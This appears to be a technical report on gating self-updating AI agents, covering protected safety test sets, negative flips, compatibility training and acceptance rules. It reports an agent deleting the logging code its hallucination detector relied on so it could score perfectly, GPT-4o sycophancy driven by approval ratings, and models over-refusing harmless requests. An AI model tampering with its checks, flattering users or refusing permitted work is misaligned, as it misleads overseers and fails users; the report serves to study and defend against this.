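
The update had passed its review. Scores on the standard test sets looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company went with the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call".

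OpenAI's written standard for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test for it. A developer can look for such gaps by marking every requirement in its written standard that no test covers. The trial with users also had a weakness, because it judged the updated model partly by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added as a training signal. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in that trial.

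An agent that can edit its own code can interfere with the measurement more directly. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system in which coding agents repeatedly rewrite themselves. In one experiment, its developers tried to stop the agents from hallucinating tool use, which means writing out a fake command and a fake result without running anything. The agent's code added special markers to the record of every real tool call. A detector then searched the text the model wrote for these markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool call.

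One version of the agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had deleted the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector could no longer detect them. Greedy acceptance would have selected this second version. The agent cheated even though the developers had hidden the detector's code from it, and they report that it cheated more often when they didn't.

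The protected set should cover the logs and monitors that the other tests depend on. A simple check is to feed the detector a known fake before each evaluation. If the detector doesn't raise an alarm, the evaluator should discard the score.

### Four questions for each behavior

These cases yield far more candidate items than a gate can strictly protect. Four questions help sort them: how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could undo it, how often the situation arises, and whether the old behavior was right.

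For severity, an evaluator could borrow the five-point scale that Ford and colleagues gave their raters, which runs from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". Its top level covers both severe and irreversible harm, but a gate should distinguish between them. A quick rollback can limit the damage from a false acceptance if the harm is severe but reversible, whereas the gate is the last chance to prevent irreversible harm.

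Undoing an update also takes more than restoring the old version. OpenAI's full rollback took about 24 hours, but it couldn't take back advice that people had already acted on. In a self-updating agent, a bad memory may also have shaped later skills. Chen and colleagues point out that one success proves that an attack works, but proving recovery means checking every place where the bad influence could come back. They surveyed several hundred papers and found little evidence on such repairs.

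Frequency matters because mild harms add up. Most sycophantic replies probably did little damage individually, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. But low frequency is a poor reason to leave out a severe and irreversible harm, and random sampling will usually miss it. If a situation comes up once in 10,000 tasks, a random sample of 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of including it, so someone has to write test items for it deliberately.

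The table applies the four questions to some made-up cases for the agent in the running example, which handles 10,000 tasks a week.

| Situation | Harm if handled badly | Can it be undone? | Times a week | What the incumbent does | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cleanup would delete the only copy of a database | Severe | No | 1 | Stops and asks (right) | Protect |
| A setup script could send out passwords | Severe | Partly, by changing them | 20 | Keeps them local (right) | Protect |
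| A customer wants a refund outside the rules | Moderate | Mostly | 50 | Declines (right) | Protect, but tolerate a few flips |
| A user asks how to kill a frozen program | Slight | Yes | 100 | Refuses (wrong) | Include, labeled "should answer" |
| A refusal opens with a long apology | None | Not applicable | 200 | Either way is fine | Leave out |

How much weight each item gets, and which ones carry a veto, depends on the acceptance rule.

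Before adding an ordinary task to the set, the evaluator should also check that it isolates the effect of updates. Mao and colleagues first confirmed that an agent with no learned skills did each of their harmless tasks safely, and they reset everything but the skill library between tasks. Any later harm therefore very likely came through the library.

### Old faults

A gate built to preserve old behavior might also preserve old mistakes. The most familiar is over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found that Llama-3-8B refused to engage with a message that only expressed the writer's pride in being Jewish. If an update fixed this, a gate that compared the new answer with the old one would record a lost refusal and might reject the update.

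The solution is to label each item with the correct behavior, regardless of what the incumbent does. The compatibility score of Bansal and colleagues is already based on such labels. If the safety labels in the running example came from the incumbent's outputs, the gate would count 5 regressions, the 3 real ones plus the candidate's 2 fixes, and would treat the 2 faults that both versions share as correct. The problem would be worse for the AFlow agent, which refused only 58 of 160 malware requests before its update. If its labels were copied from its outputs, the gate would protect the other 102 responses, most of which were successful malware.

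Al Hasan and Biswas offer a workable scheme for labeling responses as refusals, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Refusal and safe compliance both pass on a harmful request, but only safe compliance passes on a harmless one. The evaluator can then track how often the agent refuses harmless requests and how often it complies unsafely with harmful ones.

Across 21 open models, how often a model refused harmless but risky-sounding requests was almost uncorrelated with how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones (r = −0.03). Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed under 1% on both. More refusals therefore don't imply more safety, and an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score on a protected set with no harmless requests.

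A given agent may still become more harmful when it reduces its over-refusals. Comparisons across models are weak evidence of what happens when one agent changes, and the evidence on such changes points to a trade-off. When Zhao and colleagues let agents store records of their own refusals, harmful behavior rose much less, but success on harmless tasks fell. Mao and colleagues found something similar when they removed unsafe steps from saved skills. Harm in new sessions fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, and task success fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. In a variant that kept a repaired skill only if it still worked on harmless tasks, success was 52.0% and harm was 5.3%. Correct labels make it possible to measure this trade-off at the gate, but someone still has to decide how much task success to give up for a given reduction in harm.

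People can disagree about the labels. In a check by Mao and colleagues, three people judged 450 agent runs without knowing which method had produced them, and any two of them agreed about 94% of the time. At that rate, two people would disagree on about 12 of the 200 safety items in the running example, four times as many as the candidate broke. The people who maintain the set should settle such disputes before testing any candidate, and move items they can't settle out of the protected set.

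An incumbent can also pass a safety item only because it can't complete the task. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on household tasks, 39% of these cases occurred mainly because the experience had corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a task it had previously failed. These cases are still safety regressions, since the harm is new, but the incumbent had no safeguard to begin with. Evaluators should record whether the incumbent declined the task or failed at it, because almost any useful update could remove safety that depends on incompetence.

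Correcting a fault can cause harm if something else depended on it. A company whose agent refuses all questions about drug doses may never have built a check on the doses the agent gives. (Overlapping safeguards like these can also disappear one at a time over many updates.) The label should still mark answering as correct, but the company has to add the missing check before the agent starts answering.

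### Revising the set, and who may do it

A protected set needs version numbers, because a pass rate means little without knowing which items it covers. Semantic versioning, the numbering convention used for software, adapts well. Fixing a typo in an item would change the last number, and adding items would change the middle one. Removing or relabeling an item would change the first number, to warn that older results are no longer comparable. After any change beyond a typo fix, the evaluator should rerun the incumbent so that it and the candidate are compared on the same items.

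The version should also include the grader. When Mao and colleagues switched to a different AI judge, the number of combinations that caused harm in the new session fell from 15 to 14. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two AI judges agreed closely on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance, which is the most important judgment for a safety gate.

Ford and colleagues could compare two generations of models only because they kept the same 726 prompts. But a fixed set can't catch problems its writers didn't anticipate, as happened with sycophancy. A sensible compromise is to keep a fixed core for comparisons over time and a separate section that gains new items after every incident. OpenAI did the second part after the rollback, when it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

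Removing items is riskier than adding them. When a requirement becomes obsolete, for instance because a company changes its refund policy, the team should update the set and record the reason. But nobody should remove or relabel an item while a candidate that fails it is awaiting a decision, because editing the test would then be the easiest way to get the update approved.

The agent should have no write access to the protected set, the grader or the logs. *Darwin Godel Machine* suggests exploring a part of the system that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. The deployment checklist from Shao and colleagues includes a permanent log of every self-modification and human review of any attempt to change safety constraints. An agent could still propose new items, since it sees many situations that its developers don't. A person should approve each one, because a wrong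 label can loosen the gate as well as tighten it. If an item's label wrongly requires the agent to answer a dangerous question, the gate will count a refusal as a failure.

It also matters who can add or remove items. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI gave favorable numbers more weight than testers' doubts, which no test backed up. It has since committed to treating behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. A gate for self-updates could apply the same rule by letting safety testers add a provisional item that holds up a candidate until someone investigates. Removing or relabeling an item should then require approval from a person who isn't responsible for shipping the update. The argument for dividing authority this way comes from incidents like OpenAI's, since none of these studies compared ways of assigning it.

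The people who choose the items should also include some who know the groups at risk. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the models tended to protect prominent racial and religious groups better than people with disabilities. Airavata's answers to prompts about mental disability were unsafe 8.99% of the time, the highest rate for any group and model in the study. An average over all groups would have hidden this.

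## Training updates that break less

When a gate rejects a candidate for breaking part of the protected set, the agent also loses everything the candidate fixed. It would lose fewer of these fixes if candidates broke less. Several training methods reduce breakage, mostly by training the new model to keep what the old model got right as well as to be accurate. This second goal usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Most of these methods change a model's weights, so an agent that edits only its own prompt or skills can use few of them directly.

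### Penalizing new errors

A model learns by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that rises as its answers get worse. The compatibility score of Bansal and colleagues, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one keeps, can't serve as a loss because it counts whole answers. A tiny change to the weights usually leaves the count the same, so training gets no hint of which way to go. Bansal and colleagues therefore add a smooth penalty, which they call dissonance:

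- dissonance = the new model's loss on an item if the old model got that item right, and zero otherwise
- total loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

The weight λ sets the extra penalty for errors on items the old model got right. At λ = 2, such an error counts three times as much as the same error on any other item.

The experiments covered three prediction tasks: whether a convict will reoffend, whether a patient will die in hospital and whether a borrower will default. The old models were trained on 200 examples and the new ones on 5,000. Without the penalty, compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. As λ rose, compatibility at first improved with almost no loss in the new model's performance, but then performance fell more steeply.

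Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, write the total loss as (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × dissonance. At λ = 1, the far end of the trade-off curve, the new model trains only on items the old model got right, so nothing pushes it to fix the old model's mistakes. They also improved the trade-off by giving extra weight to the cases a particular user sees. On records of ten students answering exercises, the gain, measured as the area under the trade-off curve, averaged about 23%, but it ranged from over 300% for one student to slightly negative for three of the ten.

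Bansal and colleagues also tested how an update's compatibility affects the performance of human-AI teams. Workers judged 150 objects with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and working out the answer without Marvin earned nothing. Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Teams did better than those that got no update when the update brought no new errors, but worse when it brought errors on objects where Marvin used to be reliable.

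### Matching a stored index

Some parts of a system depend on a model's internal numbers as well as its answers. A photo search system, for example, turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. It computes the embeddings of all stored images once, then compares each new query's embedding with them. An agent that looks up its memories by similarity works the same way.

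A new embedding model can make an existing index useless. *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (Shen, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports 0% accuracy when queries from a new face model were used to search an index built with a separately trained old one. Both models had learned to group faces, but they put the groups in different parts of the embedding space. The usual remedy is to rebuild the whole index with the new model, which takes a lot of computation when the index holds billions of images.

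As an alternative, Shen and colleagues reuse the old face model's classifier, which names the person from the embedding during training and which developers normally ignore afterward. They freeze this classifier and attach it to the new embedding network alongside a new one. The total loss is the ordinary loss through the new classifier plus λ times the loss through the old one. Since the old classifier recognizes a person only in the region where the old embeddings put that person, the new network has to use roughly the same regions. Forcing each new embedding to lie close to the old one gave a search accuracy of only 0.5%.

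With this training, the new model's queries reached 67.2% search accuracy on the old index, up from 59.3% for the old model's queries. A variant that also handled newly added people reached 70.7%. Fully recomputing the index with the new model gave 73.9% with the constraint and 76.9% without it. The method also failed for some design changes. When the new network could output only non-negative numbers, search accuracy on the old index fell to 17.7%.

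Shen and colleagues also tested a short chain of updates, in which a third model was trained to match only the second. On the first model's index, the third model scored 36.1%, above the first model's 22.6% but below the second's 39.0%. *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (2022) handles longer chains by training each new embedding together with a function that converts it back to the old format. A system can instead convert its stored embeddings to the new format, but *PoTAS* (2026) points out that it must then process the entire old index before it can answer the first query.

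None of this does much to reduce negative flips. Shen and colleagues' practical test compares averages, so a new model can pass even if it fails many searches that used to succeed. The new model's training also uses the true labels and doesn't account for which images the old model got right. When Yan and colleagues applied the method to an image classifier, the negative flip rate was 6.39%, compared with 6.44% without it.

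### Focal distillation

Yan and colleagues built a method that targets negative flips directly. A negative flip is an item that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Training can check the old model's answer in advance, but it needs a smooth substitute for the new model's error. Using the new model's ordinary loss as that substitute gives exactly the dissonance penalty, which Yan and colleagues call the naive baseline. It did poorly on large image classifiers. On ImageNet, a standard set of photos, it lowered the negative flip rate only from 6.44% to 5.72%, and on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photos, it raised the rate from 7.77% to 11.07%. Yan and colleagues suspect that the large networks satisfied the penalty by memorizing the training images.

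Their better substitute is the distance between the two models' outputs. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation, and it passes on more than the right label. If the old model rates a photo as very likely a husky and possibly a wolf, the new one learns both ratings. For each item, the focal distillation penalty is

(α + β × [1 if the old model was right, otherwise 0]) × ½ × (distance between the two models' raw scores)²

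The bracket in front is the filter. Yan and colleagues set α = 1 and β = 5, so the filter weights imitation of the old model six times as heavily where the old model was right as where it was wrong.

Plain distillation (α = 1, β = 0), which imitates the old model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, lowered the flip rate to 3.90%. Imitating only the correct answers (α = 0, β = 1) lowered it only to 5.25%. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model has to be trained on the old one's behavior on all items to learn it well. With too strong a filter (β = 20), the flip rate was 6.94%, higher than with no treatment.

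The table gives the main ImageNet results, for an old and a new model of the same design.

| Method | Old model's error | New model's error | Negative flip rate | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 12 million |
| Dissonance penalty | 30.24% | 29.34% | 5.72% | 12 million |
| Compatible embeddings | 30.24% | 29.66% | 6.39% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 30.24% | 30.47% | 2.35% | 12 million |
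| Ensemble of 16 models | 26.07% | 25.98% | 1.70% | 187 million |

An ensemble averages the outputs of several models, which cancels many of their individual quirks. The 1.70% describes a switch from one 16-model ensemble to another, so it isn't quite comparable with the other rows. A developer whose old version is a single model can't expect the same figure, and running the ensemble takes about 16 times as much compute as running one model.

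Focal distillation reduced negative flips by 4.09 points here and added only 0.18 points of error. Since accuracy barely changed, positive flips must also have fallen, from about 6.4% to 2.1%. The new model's predictions changed less in both directions, which did little harm because that model was no better than the old one anyway. Other experiments by Yan and colleagues show that losing positive flips matters more in real upgrades. The last column divides the accuracy lost by the reduction in the negative flip rate.

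| New model | Accuracy gain without treatment | Flip rate without and with focal distillation | Accuracy lost | Accuracy lost per point of flips avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design | −0.1 points | 6.44% → 2.35% | 0.2 points | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.4 points | 4.89% → 2.92% | 0.7 points | 0.35 |
| DenseNet-161 | 7.4 points | 4.03% → 2.56% | 1.0 points | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50, more training data | 11.5 points | 3.56% → 2.44% | 4.1 points | 3.7 |

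The more the new model could improve on the old one, the more accuracy was lost for each flip avoided. This probably also explains why Bansal and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with dissonance ahead of imitation. Their old models were trained on only 200 examples, so the outputs weren't worth imitating.

Self-updates typically bring small gains, which puts them near the end of the table where avoiding negative flips loses the least accuracy. Suppose the candidate in the running example, which gains 3 points, could halve its 50 negative flips at the ResNet-50 rate of 0.35 correct answers lost per flip avoided. Avoiding 25 flips in 1,000 tasks would lose about 9 solved tasks, so the candidate would solve 721 tasks instead of 730, fixing 46 and breaking 25. A gate that allows 30 breakages would then accept it. Image classifiers are a rough guide to agents, though, and the real rate could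 be quite different.

### Constraints and votes

A developer might prefer to state the tolerance directly. Xie and colleagues start from such a rule for language classifiers: minimize the ordinary loss, provided that the negative flip rate on a chosen regression set is at most *C*. Training can't follow a count of flips, so they replace it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

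KL(old ‖ new) = sum over possible answers of P_old × log(P_old / P_new)

If the old model gives two answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the new one gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.23. If the two models agree exactly, it is zero. Xie and colleagues then move the constraint into the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + α × (KL divergence − *C*)

This step removes the guarantee. For a fixed α, subtracting the constant *C* shifts the loss equally for every choice of weights, so it doesn't affect which weights training selects. A developer who wants at most 1% flips has to adjust α instead, by trying several values and measuring the results, and the gate still has to check the candidate.

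Averaged over seven language tasks, this training cut the negative flip rate from 4.31% to 2.99% when the new model was another copy of BERT-base, and from 4.57% to 2.91% when it was the larger BERT-large. Average accuracy rose by more than a point in both cases. Part of that gain may come from longer training, since the distilled models made 6 to 8 passes through the data and the others made 4 to 6. For BERT-base, the flip rate rose on two of the seven tasks.

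A vote among five new models did better than distillation for BERT-base (1.90%) but worse for BERT-large (3.63%). To avoid having to run five models, Xie and colleagues also trained 20 and kept the one whose answers conflicted least with the other 19. On a paraphrase test, this "centric" model had a flip rate of 2.79%, compared with 4.30% for a typical single model and 3.08% for the vote. The test had only about 200 sentence pairs, so the lead over the vote means little, but the gain over a typical model is useful because it requires only choosing among trained models.

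### Averaging old and new weights

The methods so far fix the trade-off before training ends. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, adjust it afterward, by mixing the two sets of weights:

mixed weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

At α = 0 the result is the new model, and at α = 1 it is the old one. Mixing the weights works only if the new model's training started from the old model's weights. A model trained from scratch ends up in a different region of possible weights, and mixing its weights with the old model's produces a model that performs badly.

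Schumann and colleagues tested the method on three sets of short texts after adding training data. Two contain requests to a virtual assistant or a bank, and the third contains news articles.

| Method | Assistant requests | Banking requests | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch on all data | 3.3% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Continue from the old weights | 2.8% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Distillation | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
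| Elastic weight consolidation | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Mix old and new weights | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

These are negative flip rates, and the mixed model's accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of full retraining in all three cases. "Retrain from scratch" means starting again from the general-purpose language model. Elastic weight consolidation, which comes from research on forgetting, penalizes moving each weight away from its old value, more heavily for weights that mattered more to the old model's answers. Averaging 16 new models before mixing in the old weights lowered the flip rates further, to between 0.6% and 0.9%, but required 16 training runs.

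Mixing works well with a gate because changing α requires no new training. If a candidate breaks too much, the system can move it partway back toward the incumbent and test it again. Each value of α still needs its own test, and trying many values makes it more likely that one passes by luck.

The method helped less when the update added new categories as well as new examples. On the news articles, adding a fourth topic gave a flip rate of 3.6% with mixing and 3.5% with full retraining. Similarly, when Yan and colleagues increased the number of image categories from 500 to 1,000, focal distillation only reduced the rate from 8.05% to 7.37%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) argues that such flips occur because each new category narrows the margins between the existing ones, so a small shift is enough to push an item over a boundary. It proposes training that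 preserves the old margins. An agent that gains a new tool may have a similar problem, because it has one more option to choose by mistake.

### Adapters and preference training

For models that write text, Echterhoff and colleagues' MUSCLE study proposed a compatibility adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the new model and trained by distillation from both the old and new versions. The largest reduction in negative flips was 40%, in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Cutting the 10.3% flip rate they measured on HellaSwag by 40% would still leave about 6% of the items broken.

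FlipGuard, a 2024 method, applies constrained training to preference alignment, which trains a model toward answers people prefer. Because these answers are rarely just right or wrong, FlipGuard uses a reward score to detect where the model has become worse, and penalizes it in those cases for moving away from its pre-alignment version. The protection therefore depends on the quality of the reward. If users reward flattery, as they did in OpenAI's sycophancy incident, a more flattering answer counts as an improvement and triggers no penalty.

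### Forgetting and distance from the old model

Research on continual learning, which trains one model on a series of tasks, studies a closely related problem. One of its oldest remedies for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Developers who build on someone else's model often don't have its training data, but the model can generate substitute text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) tested both real and self-generated replay on small models. In one test, a 205-million-parameter model was trained on general web text and then on mathematics. Penalizing the KL divergence from the old model on replayed text gave the least forgetting, whether that text was real or self-generated. Ordinary training on the same text was only slightly worse.

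The training method also affects how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, often from other sources. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning left its scores on older benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill on the new tasks only by losing much of the model's earlier ability.

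Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model's outputs from those of the original model. A new task usually has many solutions, and a model that learns from its own answers tends to find one close to where it started. They measure this distance as the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task, which requires no data from older tasks. In a small image experiment, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. In language models, it explained 71%. Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which fine-tuning on labels chosen to solve the task with the smallest possible divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

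Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning, and they too attribute this to the model learning from its own current answers. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fine-tuning gained 11.1 points and lost an average of 38.5 on other tasks. Reinforcement learning gained 14.6 and lost nothing. Removing the usual KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most of their tests. Fine-tuning also caused far less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass. This gives a self-training agent an option that takes less compute than reinforcement learning.

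However, they doubt that distance explains the pattern. Across their runs, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation. KL divergence separated reinforcement learning from fine-tuning but worked poorly for comparing two kinds of fine-tuning. On MMLU, for example, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points at a divergence of 39 but only 28.9 points at a divergence of 48.

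Later results are inconclusive. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but each correlation was based on only six training runs. *CFA* (2026) supports the milder claim about reinforcement learning. Across four text-only models trained on single tasks, average scores on other tests moved by less than one point and the largest drop on any test was 7.2%, though models that also process images forgot much more.

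Part of the dispute is about where to measure. Distance on the new task is only a clue to what happened elsewhere, but distance on the old task limits the possible damage there. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves such a limit. If each answer scores between 0 and 1, the average score can fall by no more than the total variation distance between the two models' answers, the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of answers. A standard inequality caps that distance at √(KL / 2). The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens (the word pieces a model writes one at a time). Putting these together gives

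largest possible drop = √(*H* × *D* / 2)

where *H* is the number of tokens in an answer and *D* is the average divergence per token. For 500-token answers and a divergence of 0.001 per token, the formula allows a drop of up to 50 percentage points. To guarantee a drop of at most 5 points, the divergence would have to stay below 0.00001. The limit is real but far too loose to replace a test on the old tasks.

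These studies also measure forgetting by average scores, which alone can't show how many items an update breaks. Reinforcement learning probably breaks fewer items than fine-tuning, since it changes the model less.

### Agents that edit only text

An agent that rewrites its prompt, memory or skills has no loss to modify or weights to mix. Nobody has shown that the training methods above have equally effective versions for text updates, but some of the ideas carry over.

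Selection is the easiest to use. The agent can write several versions of an edit, run them all on the same tasks and submit the one that agrees most with the others, as Xie and colleagues did with their 20 models. The agent can also use voting, by running a task several times and taking the most common result. That would probably reduce flips from random variation, but it multiplies the compute needed for each task and works only where answers are easy to compare.

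Replay can be applied through what the agent sees when it writes an edit. If it sees only its failures, nothing prompts it to preserve its successes, so it makes sense to include tasks the incumbent solved and ask for an edit that preserves those successes. The closest tested example is Mao and colleagues' rule that repaired skills had to keep working on harmless tasks.

KL divergence also applies to text edits, because it compares outputs regardless of what changed them. If the model's token probabilities are available, an evaluator can calculate how likely the same model is to give the incumbent's answers to the protected items under the new prompt. A sharp drop in that likelihood on one item marks it for repeated testing.

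A developer can also change what surrounds the model. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a filter that leaves the answering model unchanged and decides only when it should decline to answer. The filter's threshold depends on how many originally correct answers it would discard on held-out images. In *RAGFlip*, a ready-made search component replaces an old one without retraining. The paper tests combining the results of both components as a remedy, which partly restores the old version.

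None of these methods removes the need to rerun old tasks. Sheng and Lu looked for signals in a model's responses that would predict which answers an update breaks, and found none that worked in all cases. Yan and colleagues had a similar result with image classifiers, which were less certain about the items that flipped but just as uncertain about many that didn't.

### Whether safety survives too

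It would be convenient if training that preserves accuracy also preserved safe behavior. The evidence gives little reason to assume so.

Xie and colleagues show that an overall improvement can hide a loss in one skill. They compared BERT-large with the older BERT-base on separate language skills, using 500 cases for each. Averaged over five training runs, distillation reduced negative flips on nearly every skill that had any. But on sentences that required working out whom "he" or "she" refers to, the flip rate rose from 12.3% to 41.2%. Results varied enormously between runs because a model tended to pass or fail almost every case of a given skill. Refusing a certain kind of request could behave the same way, and an update would then remove all of those refusals at once.

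Chen, Razin and colleagues included two safety datasets among their tests for forgetting, but report only the average drop across all the other tasks. With five such tasks, a 10-point loss on one safety dataset would leave the average unchanged if the other four each gained 2.5 points. Their near-zero averages for reinforcement learning are therefore weak evidence about safety.

Shao and colleagues report more worrying results. Absolute-Zero uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, the kind of training that caused the least forgetting in the studies above, yet its models became less safe in every comparison. Those runs may have changed the models more than the shorter experiments did, but they still show that training a model on its own answers doesn't ensure that it keeps refusing harmful requests.

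This follows from the losses. The dissonance penalty covers only the items in the training data, and a set of coding problems contains no requests that the agent should refuse. Distance measured on the new task misses those requests too. Distillation on all items creates a different risk, because it copies the incumbent's faults. If the incumbent were as weak on malware requests as the AFlow agent, the new model would learn its harmful answers through the base weight α. On safety items, a developer should set that weight to zero wherever the incumbent was wrong and train on the correct label instead.

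The natural remedy is to put safety items in the training data. Xie and colleagues list a user-provided regression set with high-stakes examples among their five options, but it is the only one they didn't test. Items used for training also can't be reused in the gate, because a model may learn those particular items without keeping the general behavior and still score perfectly. The developer therefore needs separate items for training and for the gate. If the 200 safety items in the running example were split evenly, the gate would have 100 left, and each broken item would change the safety score by a full point rather than half a point.

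## Writing the acceptance rule

Some candidates will cause regressions however the agent produces them, so the gate needs an exact rule for turning test results into a decision. The rules in use range from accepting any candidate with a higher average score to rejecting any with a new safety failure. The choice of rule matters because the candidate in the running example passes some of them and fails others.

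### Comparing averages

According to *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, SkillX checks a revised skill library but accepts it without testing whether the agent does better with it. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) uses a slightly stricter gate, which accepts a candidate if its average score doesn't fall. Candidates that are no better can then pile up, so the system also stores the best-scoring version and returns it at the end. The optimizer in *SkillOpt* (2026) uses greedy acceptance, which requires a strictly higher average.

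An agent's average success rate can rise even as it gets worse at many tasks. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent edited itself overnight and then succeeded in 45.2% of attempts at unfamiliar tasks, up from 41.6%. When the old and new versions made matching attempts, 15.5% of the pairs went from failure to success and 11.9% went from success to failure. On 29% of the tasks, the new version succeeded less often than the old one.

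Comparing averages makes sense when one success fully makes up for one failure, as it might for an agent that drafts slogans, but much less sense once people have learned which tasks they can leave to the agent.

### Counting fixes and breakages

Zhang's AgentDevel, the system modeled on software releases, accepts or rejects a candidate based on individual flips: how many tasks the candidate breaks, how many it fixes, and whether the fixes address the symptoms the update targeted. Zhang leaves the thresholds to each team.

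On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, AgentDevel accepted 8 of 11 candidates. None of the 8 broke more than 0.7% of the tasks that used to work. One rejected candidate fixed 42 tasks and broke 28, a regression rate of 4.0%. Greedy acceptance would have kept it for its net gain of 14 tasks. Only 41% of its fixes matched the symptoms it targeted, compared with at least 74% for every accepted candidate. This suggests that much of the gain was luck or a side effect. The other two rejected candidates broke more tasks than they fixed, so a comparison of averages would have rejected them too.

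Zhang also ran the system without this gate on WebArena, a set of web tasks. The regression rate rose from 3.1% to 14.8%, and the final test score rose from 34.2% to 35.0%, a difference well within the run-to-run variation that other studies of agents have found. However, the counts of tasks gained and lost are hard to reconcile with the reported development scores. With the gate, the agent gained 214 development tasks and lost 18, a net gain of 196. Without it, the agent gained 230 and lost 95, a net gain of 135. Both runs started from the same version, so the gated agent should have finished with the higher development score, but Zhang reports 78.5% with the gate and 81.0% without it.

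A team that reviews every release can leave the thresholds open, but doing so is risky in a loop that runs unattended. Even a human reviewer may find reasons to excuse regressions in a promising candidate. Writing down the thresholds before testing prevents this.

### SAGE

Wang and colleagues released SAGE in September 2026 as a replacement for SkillOpt's greedy gate. It runs both versions on the same pass/fail tasks and counts the wins *w* (positive flips) and the losses ℓ (negative flips). The developer chooses λ, the number of wins that make up for one loss (at least 1), along with a significance level α and a regression cap τ. The gate accepts the candidate only if all of these conditions hold:

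- The discounted gain, *w* − λℓ, is above zero.
- The *p*-value of a test on the wins and losses is below α.
- The regression rate, ℓ divided by the number of tasks the incumbent solved, is at most τ.

The test needs a break-even point. Suppose that *m* tasks flip and that a share *q* of them are wins. The discounted gain is then *qm* − λ(1 − *q*)*m*, which equals zero when *q* = λ / (1 + λ). At λ = 1, half of the flips have to be wins for the candidate to break even. At λ = 2 the share is two thirds, and at λ = 3 it is three quarters. The *p*-value is the chance of seeing at least *w* wins if the candidate were exactly at break-even:

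*p* = probability of at least *w* wins in *w* + ℓ flips, when each flip has a λ / (1 + λ) chance of being a win

Statisticians call this an exact binomial test. (The formula printed in the paper counts only results with *more* than *w* wins. That must be a slip, because it would give a single win with no losses a *p*-value of zero.)

At the usual 5% level, a candidate with 12 wins and 3 losses passes at λ = 1 but fails at λ = 2. At λ = 1, a break-even candidate would be equally likely to win or lose each flip. It would get 12 or more wins in 576 of the 32,768 equally likely outcomes of 15 flips, so *p* is about 0.018. At λ = 2, the discounted gain is still positive (12 − 6 = 6), but a break-even candidate would win two thirds of its flips. It would get 12 or more wins out of 15 about 21% of the time, so *p* is about 0.21. A candidate with no losses needs 5 wins to pass at λ = 1, 8 at λ =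 2 and 11 at λ = 3.

The cap rejects candidates that meet the other two conditions but break too many working tasks. In the running example, a candidate that fixed all 300 of the incumbent's failures and broke 100 other tasks would easily pass both conditions at λ = 2, even though one in seven of the tasks that used to work would now fail.

If λ, α and τ are all 1, SAGE is the same as greedy acceptance. Under any stricter setting, it accepts only candidates that greedy acceptance would also accept from the same incumbent. But once SAGE rejects a candidate that greedy acceptance accepts, the two gates have different incumbents and therefore receive different candidates.

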